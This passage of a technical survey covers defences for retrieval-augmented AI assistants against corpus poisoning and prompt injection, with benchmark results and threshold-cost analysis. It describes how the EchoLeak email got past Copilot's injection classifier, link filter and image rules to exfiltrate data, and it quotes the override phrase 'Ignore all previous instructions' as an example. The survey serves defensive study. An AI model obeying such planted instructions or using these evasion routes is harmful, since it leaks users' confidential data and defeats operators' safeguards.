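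Some newer defences look for the majority among vectors instead of answers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) embeds combinations of retrieved passages and finds a centre that covers most of them. With this defence and 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, Vicuna-7B answered 68% of MS MARCO questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. *RAGSentinel* (2026) estimates the direction of the genuine majority with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A few extreme vectors can't move either centre far. But embedding models give "30 days" and "90 days" nearly the same vector, so a forged passage that changes only the number may be very close to the genuine ones.

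### Comparing passages with the model's memory

If most of the retrieved passages are false, the defender needs evidence from elsewhere, such as what the model learned in training. In *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information. It then groups this passage and the retrieved ones by whether they agree, keeps each passage's source label, and drops irrelevant text. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses between them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the criteria for this choice as the type of source, whether different sources confirm each other, how often a claim appears, how thorough the information is, and the model's own confidence.

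Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer from memory conflicted with its answer from the passages on 19.2% of the questions, meaning that exactly one of the two was right. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the passages in 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would give the right answer only about half the time. Astute RAG gave the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts.

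That improvement, from 52.6% to 80% on 19.2% of the questions, adds about five percentage points to overall accuracy. Overall accuracy rose by 6.2 points, from 55.5% to 61.7%, so resolving conflicts seems to explain most of the gain.

In one example, Claude wrote from memory that Zachary Levi plays Dave Seville in the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* films. One retrieved passage seemed to support this, but four named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and answered correctly. On another test, where none of the five retrieved passages helped, ordinary RAG scored more than 50 percentage points below the same model without retrieval. Astute RAG scored close to the model without retrieval.

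If the model did not learn the fact in training, as with the shop's return period, Astute RAG has to choose between groups of retrieved passages, partly by how often each claim appears. An attacker can influence this choice by planting more pages. When Wei and colleagues planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question and retrieved five, GPT-4o with Astute RAG gave the attacker's answer to 31% of Natural Questions and 52% of HotpotQA questions.

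### A second search for each candidate answer

ShieldRAG, the defence by Wei and colleagues, looks for more evidence in the corpus as well as in the model's memory. After its word-overlap filter, the model answers from each remaining passage separately, as in RobustRAG. ShieldRAG uses these candidate answers to search again instead of counting them as votes:

1. For each candidate, the model rewrites the question to include it. The shop's question might become "Is the return period 30 days?" and "Is the return period 90 days?"
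2. The retriever finds five passages for each new question. ShieldRAG excludes the passages that supplied the candidates and filters the rest by word overlap.
3. The model summarises the new passages and leaves out claims that are irrelevant or poorly supported.
4. The model separately writes down what it remembers about the question, then answers from the summary and this memory.

The final prompt leaves out the candidates because an attacker may have supplied some of them. Including the candidates raised attack success on Natural Questions from 5% to 13%.

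Wei and colleagues tested ShieldRAG against mixed attacks. They created each poisoned passage with one of three methods, chosen at random: PoisonedRAG, an attack that optimises text against the retriever, and one that adds false signs of authority, such as recent dates and institutional endorsements. The passages for a question all supported the same false answer but had less in common than passages from a single method. The table lists correct answers first and attack success second, for Llama-3.1-8B with five poisoned passages per question.

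| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% / 88% | 30% / 64% | 36% / 66% |
| RobustRAG | 12% / 84% | 29% / 58% | 35% / 56% |
| Astute RAG | 39% / 44% | 64% / 20% | 70% / 23% |
| TrustRAG | 45% / 21% | 68% / 13% | 75% / 14% |
| ShieldRAG | 57% / 14% | 77% / 5% | 80% / 10% |

ShieldRAG did best on all three sets, but its lead was smaller with one poisoned passage per question. On Natural Questions, it answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 78% for TrustRAG, and attacks succeeded 3% of the time against both.

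However, the same model without retrieval answered 56%, 81% and 82% of the questions in the three sets correctly, so ShieldRAG was only about as accurate as the model alone under the heaviest attack. When the corpus was clean, ShieldRAG was more accurate than the model alone, answering 63%, 87% and 90% correctly.

In one of the paper's examples, the model also relies on memory. The only retrieved passages that gave the number of seasons of the television series *The O.C.* were two forgeries, which put it at five. The second search found nothing useful, and the model gave the right answer, four, from memory. When the researchers left out the step that writes down the model's memory, accuracy on Natural Questions under five poisoned passages fell from 77% to 68%, and attack success rose from 5% to 14%. Even that test can't show how ShieldRAG would perform on private documents, because the model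 could still use what it had learned in training.

The second search itself contributes to the defense. Attack success rose from 5% to 22% when the model formed a single candidate from all the filtered passages together, and from 5% to 19% when the second search could return the original sources. Allowing those sources also raised the share of questions with at least one poisoned passage in the new evidence from 58% to 96%. Even without them, the second search often finds more of the attacker's pages.

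ShieldRAG makes an average of nine calls to the language model per question, compared with one for ordinary RAG, and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long.

### A policy that changed last week

Suppose the shop extended its return period from 30 to 45 days last week. It updated the policy page but forgot the FAQ, the delivery leaflet and the order confirmation. Three outdated documents now contradict the one correct page, even though nobody has attacked the system.

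A vote gives the outdated answer, 30 days, instead of the policy page's 45. ReliabilityRAG keeps the three outdated pages even if the policy page ranks first, because it uses rank only to break ties. ShieldRAG excludes the policy page from its second search because that page supplied a candidate answer, and no other page can confirm the 45 days. GuardRAG might get this case right by accident, because it removes large groups of similar passages.

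The shop can prefer newer pages, using the dates in its own ingestion records instead of those in the text. Xiang and colleagues do not count dates as reliable because attackers can manipulate them, and one of the attacks in the ShieldRAG tests adds recent dates to exploit a preference for newer pages. The shop can also name the policy page as the authority on the return period and withdraw or update every page that repeats the old figure.

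### An answer spread over two pages

In the earlier sale-item example, the answer of 15 days depends on two pages. When the model reads each page separately, it answers "30 days" from one and "half the usual period" from the other, so a vote between those answers can't produce 15 days.

RobustRAG's keyword method might let the model work out an answer that depends on two pages. With only two answers, its threshold is 0.4, so it keeps every keyword, and the model could combine "half the usual period" with "30 days". But a threshold that low also lets in any keyword from a forged page. ReliabilityRAG passes on both pages unless its contradiction detector flags the two answers as contradictory. In that case it keeps only one page, and the model can't work out the answer.

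RobustRAG can also put several passages in each group, which leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, so two forgeries in different groups can corrupt half the votes. Xiang and colleagues found that groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy on news questions but reduced the certified share. They suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones. The shop's assistant could first ask for the usual return period and then for the rule on sale items, checking each answer separately.

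### One false claim on many sites

Suppose a user asks an assistant that searches the web whether a heater is safe. A news agency wrongly reported that the manufacturer had recalled it, and eight of the ten retrieved pages paraphrase that report. On the other two, a safety regulator and an independent tester say there was no recall.

Suppose eight of ten retrieved pages reword the same false report and the other two contradict it. A majority vote picks the false answer, and ReliabilityRAG keeps the eight pages because they agree. A robustness certificate doesn't help, because it assumes that only a few passages are bad. A second search that excludes the original passages may still find more copies, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them can't guarantee independent evidence. Removing near-duplicates catches pages that reprint the report word for word but probably misses reworded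 ones.

The operator can count one vote per original source instead of one per page. If the eight pages name the agency as their source, they get one vote between them, and the true answer wins by two to one. When pages don't name their source, which is often the case, a program could look for signs of copying, such as shared quotations or the same unusual mistake, but an attacker can avoid leaving them.

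### A model with outdated knowledge

Suppose the shop's return period was 14 days when the developers trained the model, and an old help page still lists that figure. The model writes "14 days" from memory, and Astute RAG groups this with the old page. The two seem to confirm each other, although the model may have learned the figure from that page.

News questions have a similar problem, because the events may be more recent than the training data. Without retrieval, the two small models that Xiang and colleagues tested answered only 2% and 8% of the short news questions correctly. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, Astute RAG lowered accuracy on these questions without any attack, from 77% to 60% with GPT-4o-mini and from 64% to 43% with Mistral-7B. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 64% to 66%. The comparison can therefore lower accuracy when retrieval is working well, though the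 tests don't show how much of the loss came from outdated memory.

An operator can limit the comparison to facts that rarely change, such as a country's capital or a book's author. When a page conflicts with the model's memory about prices, policies or recent events, checking the page's source and date is better than rejecting it.

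## Instructions and harmful content inside relevant passages

Passage D is the policy page with an added sentence addressed to the model. Comparing passages does not expose it, because its 30-day figure matches the FAQ. Content safety concerns what a passage may lead the model to do or reveal, so a relevant, fully accurate passage can still be unsafe.

An unsafe passage may contain instructions to the model, harmful material or private data. D's added sentence is an instruction, known as a prompt injection. A page that explains how to make a toxic gas from two of the shop's cleaning products contains no instructions to the model, but the shop would not want the assistant to repeat it. A support ticket with a customer's home address does harm only if the wrong person reads it. A check for one of these problems can easily miss another. Llama Guard 3, a small model that Meta trained to recognise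 harmful content, caught 42% of the injections that Shire and Kim (2026) tested it on in *PIDS-Bench*.

Outsiders often have a legitimate way to add text to a corpus. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives product reviews and support tickets as examples. If a shop indexes its reviews, a reviewer can include instructions to the model in a review. Filtering customers' questions doesn't help, because the customer whose question retrieves that review has typed nothing suspicious. One review can affect everyone whose question retrieves it.

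### Making hidden text visible

An attacker can hide the added sentence from the shop's staff. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists methods such as text in the background colour, tiny text, invisible PDF layers and text outside the visible part of the page. A reviewer sees an ordinary policy, but the ingestion program may extract the hidden sentence with the rest.

*PhantomLint* argues that a check should not depend on how the text is hidden, since a program that searches only for white letters would miss tiny ones. A more general ingestion check extracts the text stored in each file, then turns each page into an image and reads that with optical character recognition (OCR). Words that appear only in the stored text are probably hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that both readings are needed because a detector that reads only stored text may miss words that exist only in an image, while one that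 uses only OCR may miss text hidden in the file.

Some hidden text is harmless. Scanned manuals often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and web pages include image descriptions for blind readers. A scan's text layer should match the visible page apart from a few reading errors, so the shop can accept layers that match. It could leave all other hidden text out of the index, which would remove hidden instructions without needing to identify them but would also remove the image descriptions.

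None of these checks detects an instruction written in visible text. Microsoft (2025) points out that even a plain text file can contain an injection.

### Classifiers that look for instructions

Searching for a list of suspicious phrases takes less computation than any other test for visible instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 such phrases because trained detectors would have needed too much computation. Attackers can easily evade a phrase list by rewording their instructions. Shire and Kim's rule-based detector caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts, most of them about security.

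A trained classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned on examples of injected and harmless text. It can score every passage at ingestion, or only the retrieved ones at query time. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen such detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate assistants that read records such as calendars and customer orders, and BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and programming answers. Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 ordinary passages from emails, web pages and software documentation, which are closer to what most RAG systems retrieve.

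The table's second column gives the share of ordinary passages each detector flagged at its default threshold. The other columns give the share of injected texts each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the same benchmark.

| Detector | Ordinary passages flagged | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
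| Prismor | 57.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard leads on BIPIA but fails almost completely on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it on attack sentences that were not in its training data, but they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of text as those that were. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It detected 52% of the records containing those sentences and 56% of the records containing sentences it had not trained on, so training on the sentences did not help it detect them inside a record.

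Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of their attack texts in its training data. Its developers had trained it on inputs of a similar form, with instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. However, it caught only 38% of the attacks in BIPIA's emails, tables and programming answers. The shop can't tell from a published score how well a detector will do on its reviews and policy pages. It could plant harmless test instructions in copies of those pages and count how many the detector finds. All these detection rates would fall against an attacker who adapts to the detector, and Liu treats them as upper bounds.

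False alarms also prevent agents from completing tasks. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged at least one harmless output in 60% of AgentDojo's tasks, which would have stopped those tasks. One of the flagged outputs was a message confirming a password change. False alarms usually do less harm in RAG, where the model can often answer from the other passages, unless the flagged passage is the only one with the answer.

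A classifier can also work with the retriever. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) scored each page on its relevance, on signs that someone had written it to rank high, and on how likely it was to contain instructions. They set the threshold so that the check quarantined at most 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration sample. On 300 scientific questions, the share of cases in which the planted page reached the top ten fell from 94% to 16% with keyword search. The reduction was similar with two other retrievers. But the planted pages followed four patterns they had already used during development, so a new pattern might get through more often.

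### Removing the sentence and keeping the page

Dropping D would also lose the information about the 30 days. A filter that removes only the added sentence would keep that information, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to do this.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy a text without its injected instructions. They started from 19,000 examples in Alpaca, a public collection of tasks, each with a text to work on. For each example, they trained the model on one clean copy of the text, which it had to reproduce unchanged, and three copies with a planted instruction. The filter has to run at query time because it takes the user's question as input along with the text, which lets it keep harmless commands that the question calls for.

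On three benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2%, while task performance fell by about one percentage point. For a filter that edits text, the drop in task performance is a more useful measure of false alarms than the number of passages it changes.

*AutoDojo* (2026), an independent benchmark, reports less favourable results. The next table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, then the success rate of a fixed set of attacks.

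| Defence | GitHub tasks | Shopping | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% / 41% | 35% / 29% | 40% / 80% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 5% / 9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 15% |
| PIGuard | 30% / 0% | 40% / 0% | 5% / 19% |
| DataFilter | 60% / 23% | 20% / 8% | 45% / 32% |

DataFilter preserved far more of the assistant's usefulness than the ProtectAI classifier, but it let through many more attacks than the results in its paper suggest. Task completion rates change in steps of five percentage points, so each group probably has only about 20 tasks, and a difference of five or ten points means little.

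*PromptArmor* (2025) uses a language model with no special training to find and delete injected text. With GPT-4o as the filter, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 54.5% to below 1%, and the false-positive and miss rates were also below 1%. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method because its code was not available. Across three benchmarks, their version left average attack success at 5.9% and reduced performance by 4.1 points.

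Other work also favours editing over blocking. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 61% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with no defence, 32% with a detector that blocked suspicious outputs, and 68% with a filter that removed the suspicious text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes a filter that removes sentences that fit poorly with the question and the surrounding text, or that read like commands. It also removes neighbouring sentences that seem to belong with them.

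Removing an injection doesn't restore the text it replaced. In one AgentDojo task, the injection replaced the details of a bill that the assistant was supposed to pay. If an attacker had replaced D's sentence about the 30 days, the cleaned page would not answer the customer's question. An operator should therefore run the sufficiency check after this filter.

### Harmful material and private data

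Harmful-content classifiers such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard check text for content such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. They can run at ingestion, but their developers built them mainly to judge users' questions and models' answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that Llama Guard 2 had limited accuracy on documents, and they marked a document as unsafe only if a second model also classified it as unsafe.

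Whether a passage is harmful also depends on the question. A safety leaflet that warns customers never to mix two cleaning products is useful to most of them, but someone who wants to produce the toxic gas could use the same warning as instructions. If the shop removed the leaflet, careful customers would lose the warning.

Before a passage enters the index, a program can search it for patterns that indicate private data, such as card numbers and postal addresses, then mask the data or label the passage. Access control determines who may read a labelled passage. Microsoft lets customers mark files with sensitivity labels and can stop its Copilot assistant from summarising files with certain labels.

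### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Access rules keep unauthorized readers from opening a document, but an attacker can try to make an authorized reader's assistant leak it. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security showed that a single email could do this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and they reported the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, to Microsoft. Copilot is a RAG system that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats, so anyone who can email an employee can add a passage to that employee's corpus.

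The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the retriever could return the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put sensitive information from those documents in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

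Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack got past three checks:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The email never mentioned an AI system, and its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, so the classifier passed it.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
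- A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. One approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses on request.

The researchers also made the email long and divided it into sections on different subjects, so that many questions would match some part of it. A hub check on single passages might miss this, because each section matches only one kind of question. The check would be more likely to catch the email if it added up the hits for all passages from the same source.

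The employee was allowed to read every document in the attack, so a permission filter had nothing to remove. Copilot created the problem by putting a stranger's email and confidential files into the same prompt. In Ravia's view, the clearest warning sign was the email's request for information that the email did not contain.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished the repair on its own servers in May. The public advisory followed on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

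Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the type of link used in the attack from incoming external content. Organisations can also restrict Copilot's use of external messages. That setting stops attackers from reaching Copilot through those messages, but Copilot can no longer answer questions about messages from customers and suppliers.

In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that its approach does not rely on blocking every injection. It also marks external text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, blocks known ways of sending data out, and asks the user to approve certain actions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, counts a dozen products with similar flaws. In each, the model could read private data, read untrusted text, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities stops this kind of data theft even if the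 classifier fails.

### Unsafe answers from safe passages

A model can also give a harmful answer when every retrieved passage is harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze tested eleven models on 5,592 questions that a model should refuse to answer. Each model answered without retrieval and then with five paragraphs retrieved from English Wikipedia, and Llama Guard 2 classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Retrieval raised Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%.

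Unsafe content in the paragraphs caused only part of this increase. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five paragraphs was unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for some of the models.

| Model | No passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
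| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Nine of the eleven models gave more unsafe answers with safe passages than with no passages. Gemma was one of the exceptions, but it declined to answer 22% of harmless questions, so its low rate of unsafe answers partly reflects poor reading. Some passages counted as safe may have contained harmful details, because a passage counted as unsafe only if both judges objected. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found the rule effective.

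An and colleagues identified two ways in which models produce harmful answers. Sometimes the model turned harmless information to a harmful use. In one case, it used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In other cases, the model added dangerous knowledge from its training, despite instructions to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not prepare models well for requests to summarise sources.

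Screening passages one at a time can't prevent either. The GPS passage is harmless, and most people who ask about it have harmless reasons. No filter on the passages can remove what the model learned in training. Even if a perfect filter had replaced every unsafe passage with a safe one, Llama-3-8B's rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to about 7.9%. An operator also needs to check the question before the search and the answer before the user reads it.

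The effect does not appear in every model. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Unsafe answers were always most common when the answer was in the documents. On-topic documents without the answer raised the rate clearly for Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly for Phi-4, but not for the other three models. Random documents gave the lowest rates, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the problem.

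Screening is still worthwhile for passages that contain a harmful answer, because Qwen answered 16% of the harmful questions accurately without documents and 83% when its prompt included the answer.

### A security manual and a recipe

Suppose a page of the shop's security handbook quotes a typical injection, "Ignore all previous instructions", so that staff can recognise it. A phrase list would flag the page, and many trained classifiers probably would too.

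Shire and Kim measured false alarms with 1,472 harmless prompts. Most discussed security or the workings of AI models, and some contained ordinary commands. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on a standard test, where a score of 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of those the researchers wrote to be difficult.

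A different threshold would not solve the problem. As long as the F1 score stayed at 0.95 or higher, the detector flagged at least 23% of the public prompts on average. Training it on more harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts the researchers wrote but left many on the public ones. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so an ordinary corpus would produce fewer, but a company that sells security software might have a corpus full of similar text.

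An older benchmark, NotInject, from *InjecGuard* (2024), tests whether injection detectors wrongly flag 339 harmless sentences that contain one, two or three words common in attacks. Harmful-content classifiers can also wrongly flag these sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while ShieldGemma flagged none. *CAPTURE* (2025) places the words in realistic contexts, such as conversations about films or shares.

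Exempting the handbook by its hash, as with the glossary, would be risky because the model may obey an instruction quoted on a genuine page. Deleting the quotation would be safe, but an employee who asks what an injection looks like needs to read it. The assistant could give that employee a link to the page and keep the quotation out of the prompt.

A recipe causes the opposite problem, because it is full of commands that aren't meant for the model. If the shop sells bread machines, its corpus may include a recipe booklet that tells the reader to add the flour, press start and wait three hours. *AlignSentinel* (2026) notes that existing detectors typically treat any text containing an instruction as malicious, and instead sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that fit it, and text without instructions. The recipe's instructions fit the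 task if the customer asked how to bake bread.

DataFilter is also meant to keep commands needed to answer the question, but it prompts its filter model to remove imperative sentences and questions that don't support the user's task. If the customer asks only which flour to buy, the filter may delete the baking steps, which does little harm. It could do more harm to an FAQ entry by removing the question and leaving an answer that makes no sense without it.

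The instructions in the EchoLeak email, like those in the recipe, seemed to address a human reader, so a detector that passes every command that appears meant for people would pass the attack along with the recipe. Their content and source distinguish them better. The recipe comes from the manufacturer and concerns flour and water, while the email came from a stranger and asked for secrets from other documents.

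## How strict a check should be

A check removes passages whose suspicion score is above a threshold. Its operating point is that threshold together with the miss rate and false-positive rate it produces. AUROC is the chance that a bad passage scores higher than a good one. It does not depend on the threshold, so a check with a high AUROC can still let nearly every bad passage through if the threshold is too high.

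### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Suppose a check gives eight of the shop's passages these scores:

| Passages | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Good | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.30 |
| Bad | 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 |

There are 16 ways to pair a good passage with a bad one. The bad passage has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. What the check does with this ranking depends on the threshold:

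| Threshold | Bad passages missed | Good passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.32 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.15 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

At 0.50, a common default, the check does nothing at all.

An operator can set the threshold from good passages alone. If it equals the 99th percentile of their scores, the check should remove about 1% of good passages. This sets only the false-positive rate, and the miss rate still depends on the attack. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that examine the retrieval scores of a whole list, such as the gaps between them, and make the system abstain if the list looks unusual. They used 500 clean questions to set thresholds that about 1% of clean lists would trigger. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question, two of these detectors each stopped 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer. With five poisoned passages and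 the same thresholds, neither detector stopped any of the 96 such replies. A single poisoned passage probably stood out from the others in the list, while five could fill the list and have similar scores.

A threshold can also be too strict. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes FilterRAG, which compares a passage's words with those of the question and its answer. On MS MARCO, loosening the required match between words from 1.0 to 0.6 lowered attack success and raised accuracy. Below 0.6, attack success kept falling but accuracy fell too, so choosing the setting by attack success alone would have given users worse answers.

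### Ten poisoned passages in 100,000

Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves 100,000 passages in a month, and 10 of them are poisoned. A check with a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 9 of the 10. It also removes about 5,000 of the 99,990 good passages, so only about one in 560 of the passages it removes is poisoned.

The same check looks excellent in a test where half of the 100,000 passages are poisoned. It catches 45,000 poisoned passages and removes 2,500 good ones, so 95% of what it removes is poisoned. Most experiments resemble this case because they ask only questions that someone has attacked. In real use, attackers target only a small fraction of questions, and nearly all false alarms occur on the rest.

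If the assistant retrieves five passages per question, the 100,000 passages come from 20,000 questions. If false alarms occur at random, 23% of those questions lose at least one good passage, since 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. Most of the affected questions would still have another passage with the answer. But if each question had only one such passage, the check would leave about 1,000 customers without their answer while stopping nine poisoned passages.

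Adding checks increases the loss of good passages. If three independent checks each remove 5% of good passages, a good passage has a 0.95³ = 0.857 probability of passing all three, so together they remove about 14%. The total would be 5% if all three flagged the same good passages and 15% if no two flagged the same one.

The operator could instead remove a passage only when at least two of the three checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, this lowers the false-positive rate to 0.7% but raises the miss rate to 2.8%, compared with 0.1% when one flag is enough. Voting makes sense only for checks that look for the same problem. For example, the operator has to remove a passage that the customer isn't allowed to read, even if it passes every test for poisoning.

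Errors are often not independent, as the defence RAGuard illustrates. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* introduces this filter, which retrieves 15 passages instead of five and divides each into two halves. A small language model, GPT-2, measures how surprising the words in each half are. RAGuard removes a passage if any of these is true:

- The difference between the two halves is among the highest or lowest 2.5% in a reference sample.
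- The more surprising half is among the most surprising 2.5%.
- The passage's similarity to the question is among the highest 2.5%.

Together, these rules cover four extremes of 2.5% each, so they could remove up to 10% of good passages.

The paper's security proof multiplies the miss rates of the three tests, because a poisoned passage has to pass them all. But the first two tests use the same pair of numbers, so a fluent passage that passes one will often pass the other. If each test missed 40% of poisoned passages, the product would be 6.4%, but the real miss rate would be 40% if they all missed the same passages.

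### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

How many good passages an operator should give up to stop a bad one depends on the harm each error does. Suppose a passage has probability p of being poisoned. Admitting a poisoned passage does harm M, and losing a good one costs F. The expected cost of admitting the passage is p × M, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p) × F. Blocking costs less when

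p × M > (1 − p) × F

Dividing by F and writing r for M/F gives p × r > 1 − p, and therefore

p > 1 / (1 + r)

If admitting a poisoned passage does 19 times as much harm as blocking a good one, the operator should block every passage with more than a 1/20 (5%) chance of being poisoned. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/100 (1%). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

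In the example with 100,000 passages, a flagged passage has only a 0.18% chance of being poisoned. That is below 1%, so the shop should not block it on this evidence even if r is 99. Blocking would be justified only if r were above about 555, the number of good passages the check flags for each poisoned one.

The right value of r depends on how much harm a false passage could do. A false return period might cost the shop a few refunds, but a false drug dose could kill someone. The right value also depends on how much harm comes from losing a good passage. Removing one of five pages that give the return period does little harm, while removing the only one leaves the question unanswered. If a page is known to be the only source, the system should use a lower r for it, which raises the threshold.

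Kumar and Sahaym credit the rule to a 2001 paper by Elkan. They found that none of the published defences they surveyed sets its threshold according to the harm that errors would cause. The operators of two very different systems would therefore get the same default threshold.

### Scores as probabilities

The cost rule requires p to be a calibrated probability. For example, about 5% of the passages that score 0.05 should be poisoned. Cosine similarity isn't a probability, and a classifier's output may not be calibrated even if it lies between 0 and 1.

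Even a score that was calibrated during testing can be far off in use, because poisoned passages are much rarer there. If nothing else changes, the operator can correct for this with odds, which are the probability of poison divided by the probability of no poison:

odds in use = odds from the score × (overall odds in use / overall odds in the test)

Suppose half of the test passages were poisoned, so the overall odds of poisoning in the test were 1. A passage that scores 0.9 has odds of 9. In use, only 10 of 100,000 passages are poisoned, so the overall odds are about 0.0001. The passage's corrected odds are then 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009, or a probability of about 0.09%. Even an operator with r = 99 would admit it.

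The correction fails if the attacker writes passages unlike those in the test. When Kumar and Sahaym adjusted their scorer for how common poison was, total harm stayed the same on medical and financial questions and rose by more than half on legal ones.

An operator without examples of poisoned passages can't calibrate a probability but can still limit false alarms with a percentile. For relevance scores, the conformal cut-offs described earlier limit the share of relevant passages lost. Both methods need reference passages that resemble the ones being checked. RAGuard's paper describes taking its percentiles from 1,000 random texts in the database. For similarity to the question, this would make the filter remove almost everything, because the top 15 results of a search will nearly always be closer to the question than 97.5% of random texts. The paper reports few false alarms, so its program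 presumably did something else. Kumar and Sahaym took their percentiles from passages retrieved for other questions.

### Review, down-ranking and abstention

Blocking is not the only response to a suspicious passage. A person could review it instead. Suppose a review costs c, measured in units of the cost of losing one good passage, and the reviewer is always right. Review is then the cheapest option when

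c / r < p < 1 − c

With r = 19 and c = 0.2, the shop should send passages to a reviewer if their chance of being poisoned is between about 1% and 80%. It should admit those below this range and block those above it. The 5,009 passages flagged in the earlier example each have a 0.18% chance of being poisoned, so even reviewing them would not be worthwhile. At one minute each, the review would take 83 hours.

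Sending passages to a reviewer works better at ingestion, because a new page can wait a day before it becomes searchable. At query time, a customer won't wait for a reviewer, so the system has to withhold or admit the passage first and send it for review afterwards.

Down-ranking a passage is suitable when its relevance, age or source is in doubt and a better passage can take its place. It offers little protection against prompt injection, because the model reads the whole prompt and an instruction in the fifth passage may work as well as one in the first. In that case, the system should remove the instruction or block the passage.

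Abstaining is best when the remaining passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, or when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. However, an attacker can exploit a system that abstains easily by planting passages that trigger the check. This could stop the shop's assistant from answering questions about returns, even if it never gives a false answer.

### Ten defences on the same passages

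*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how published filters behave at the thresholds they actually use. The researchers compared seven published filters and three versions of their own scorer on four corpora of 21,000 to 33,530 documents: general Wikipedia text, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. For each corpus, they used 40 targeted questions to train their scorer, 20 to set thresholds and 40 for testing. They ran every defence on the same ten retrieved passages per question.

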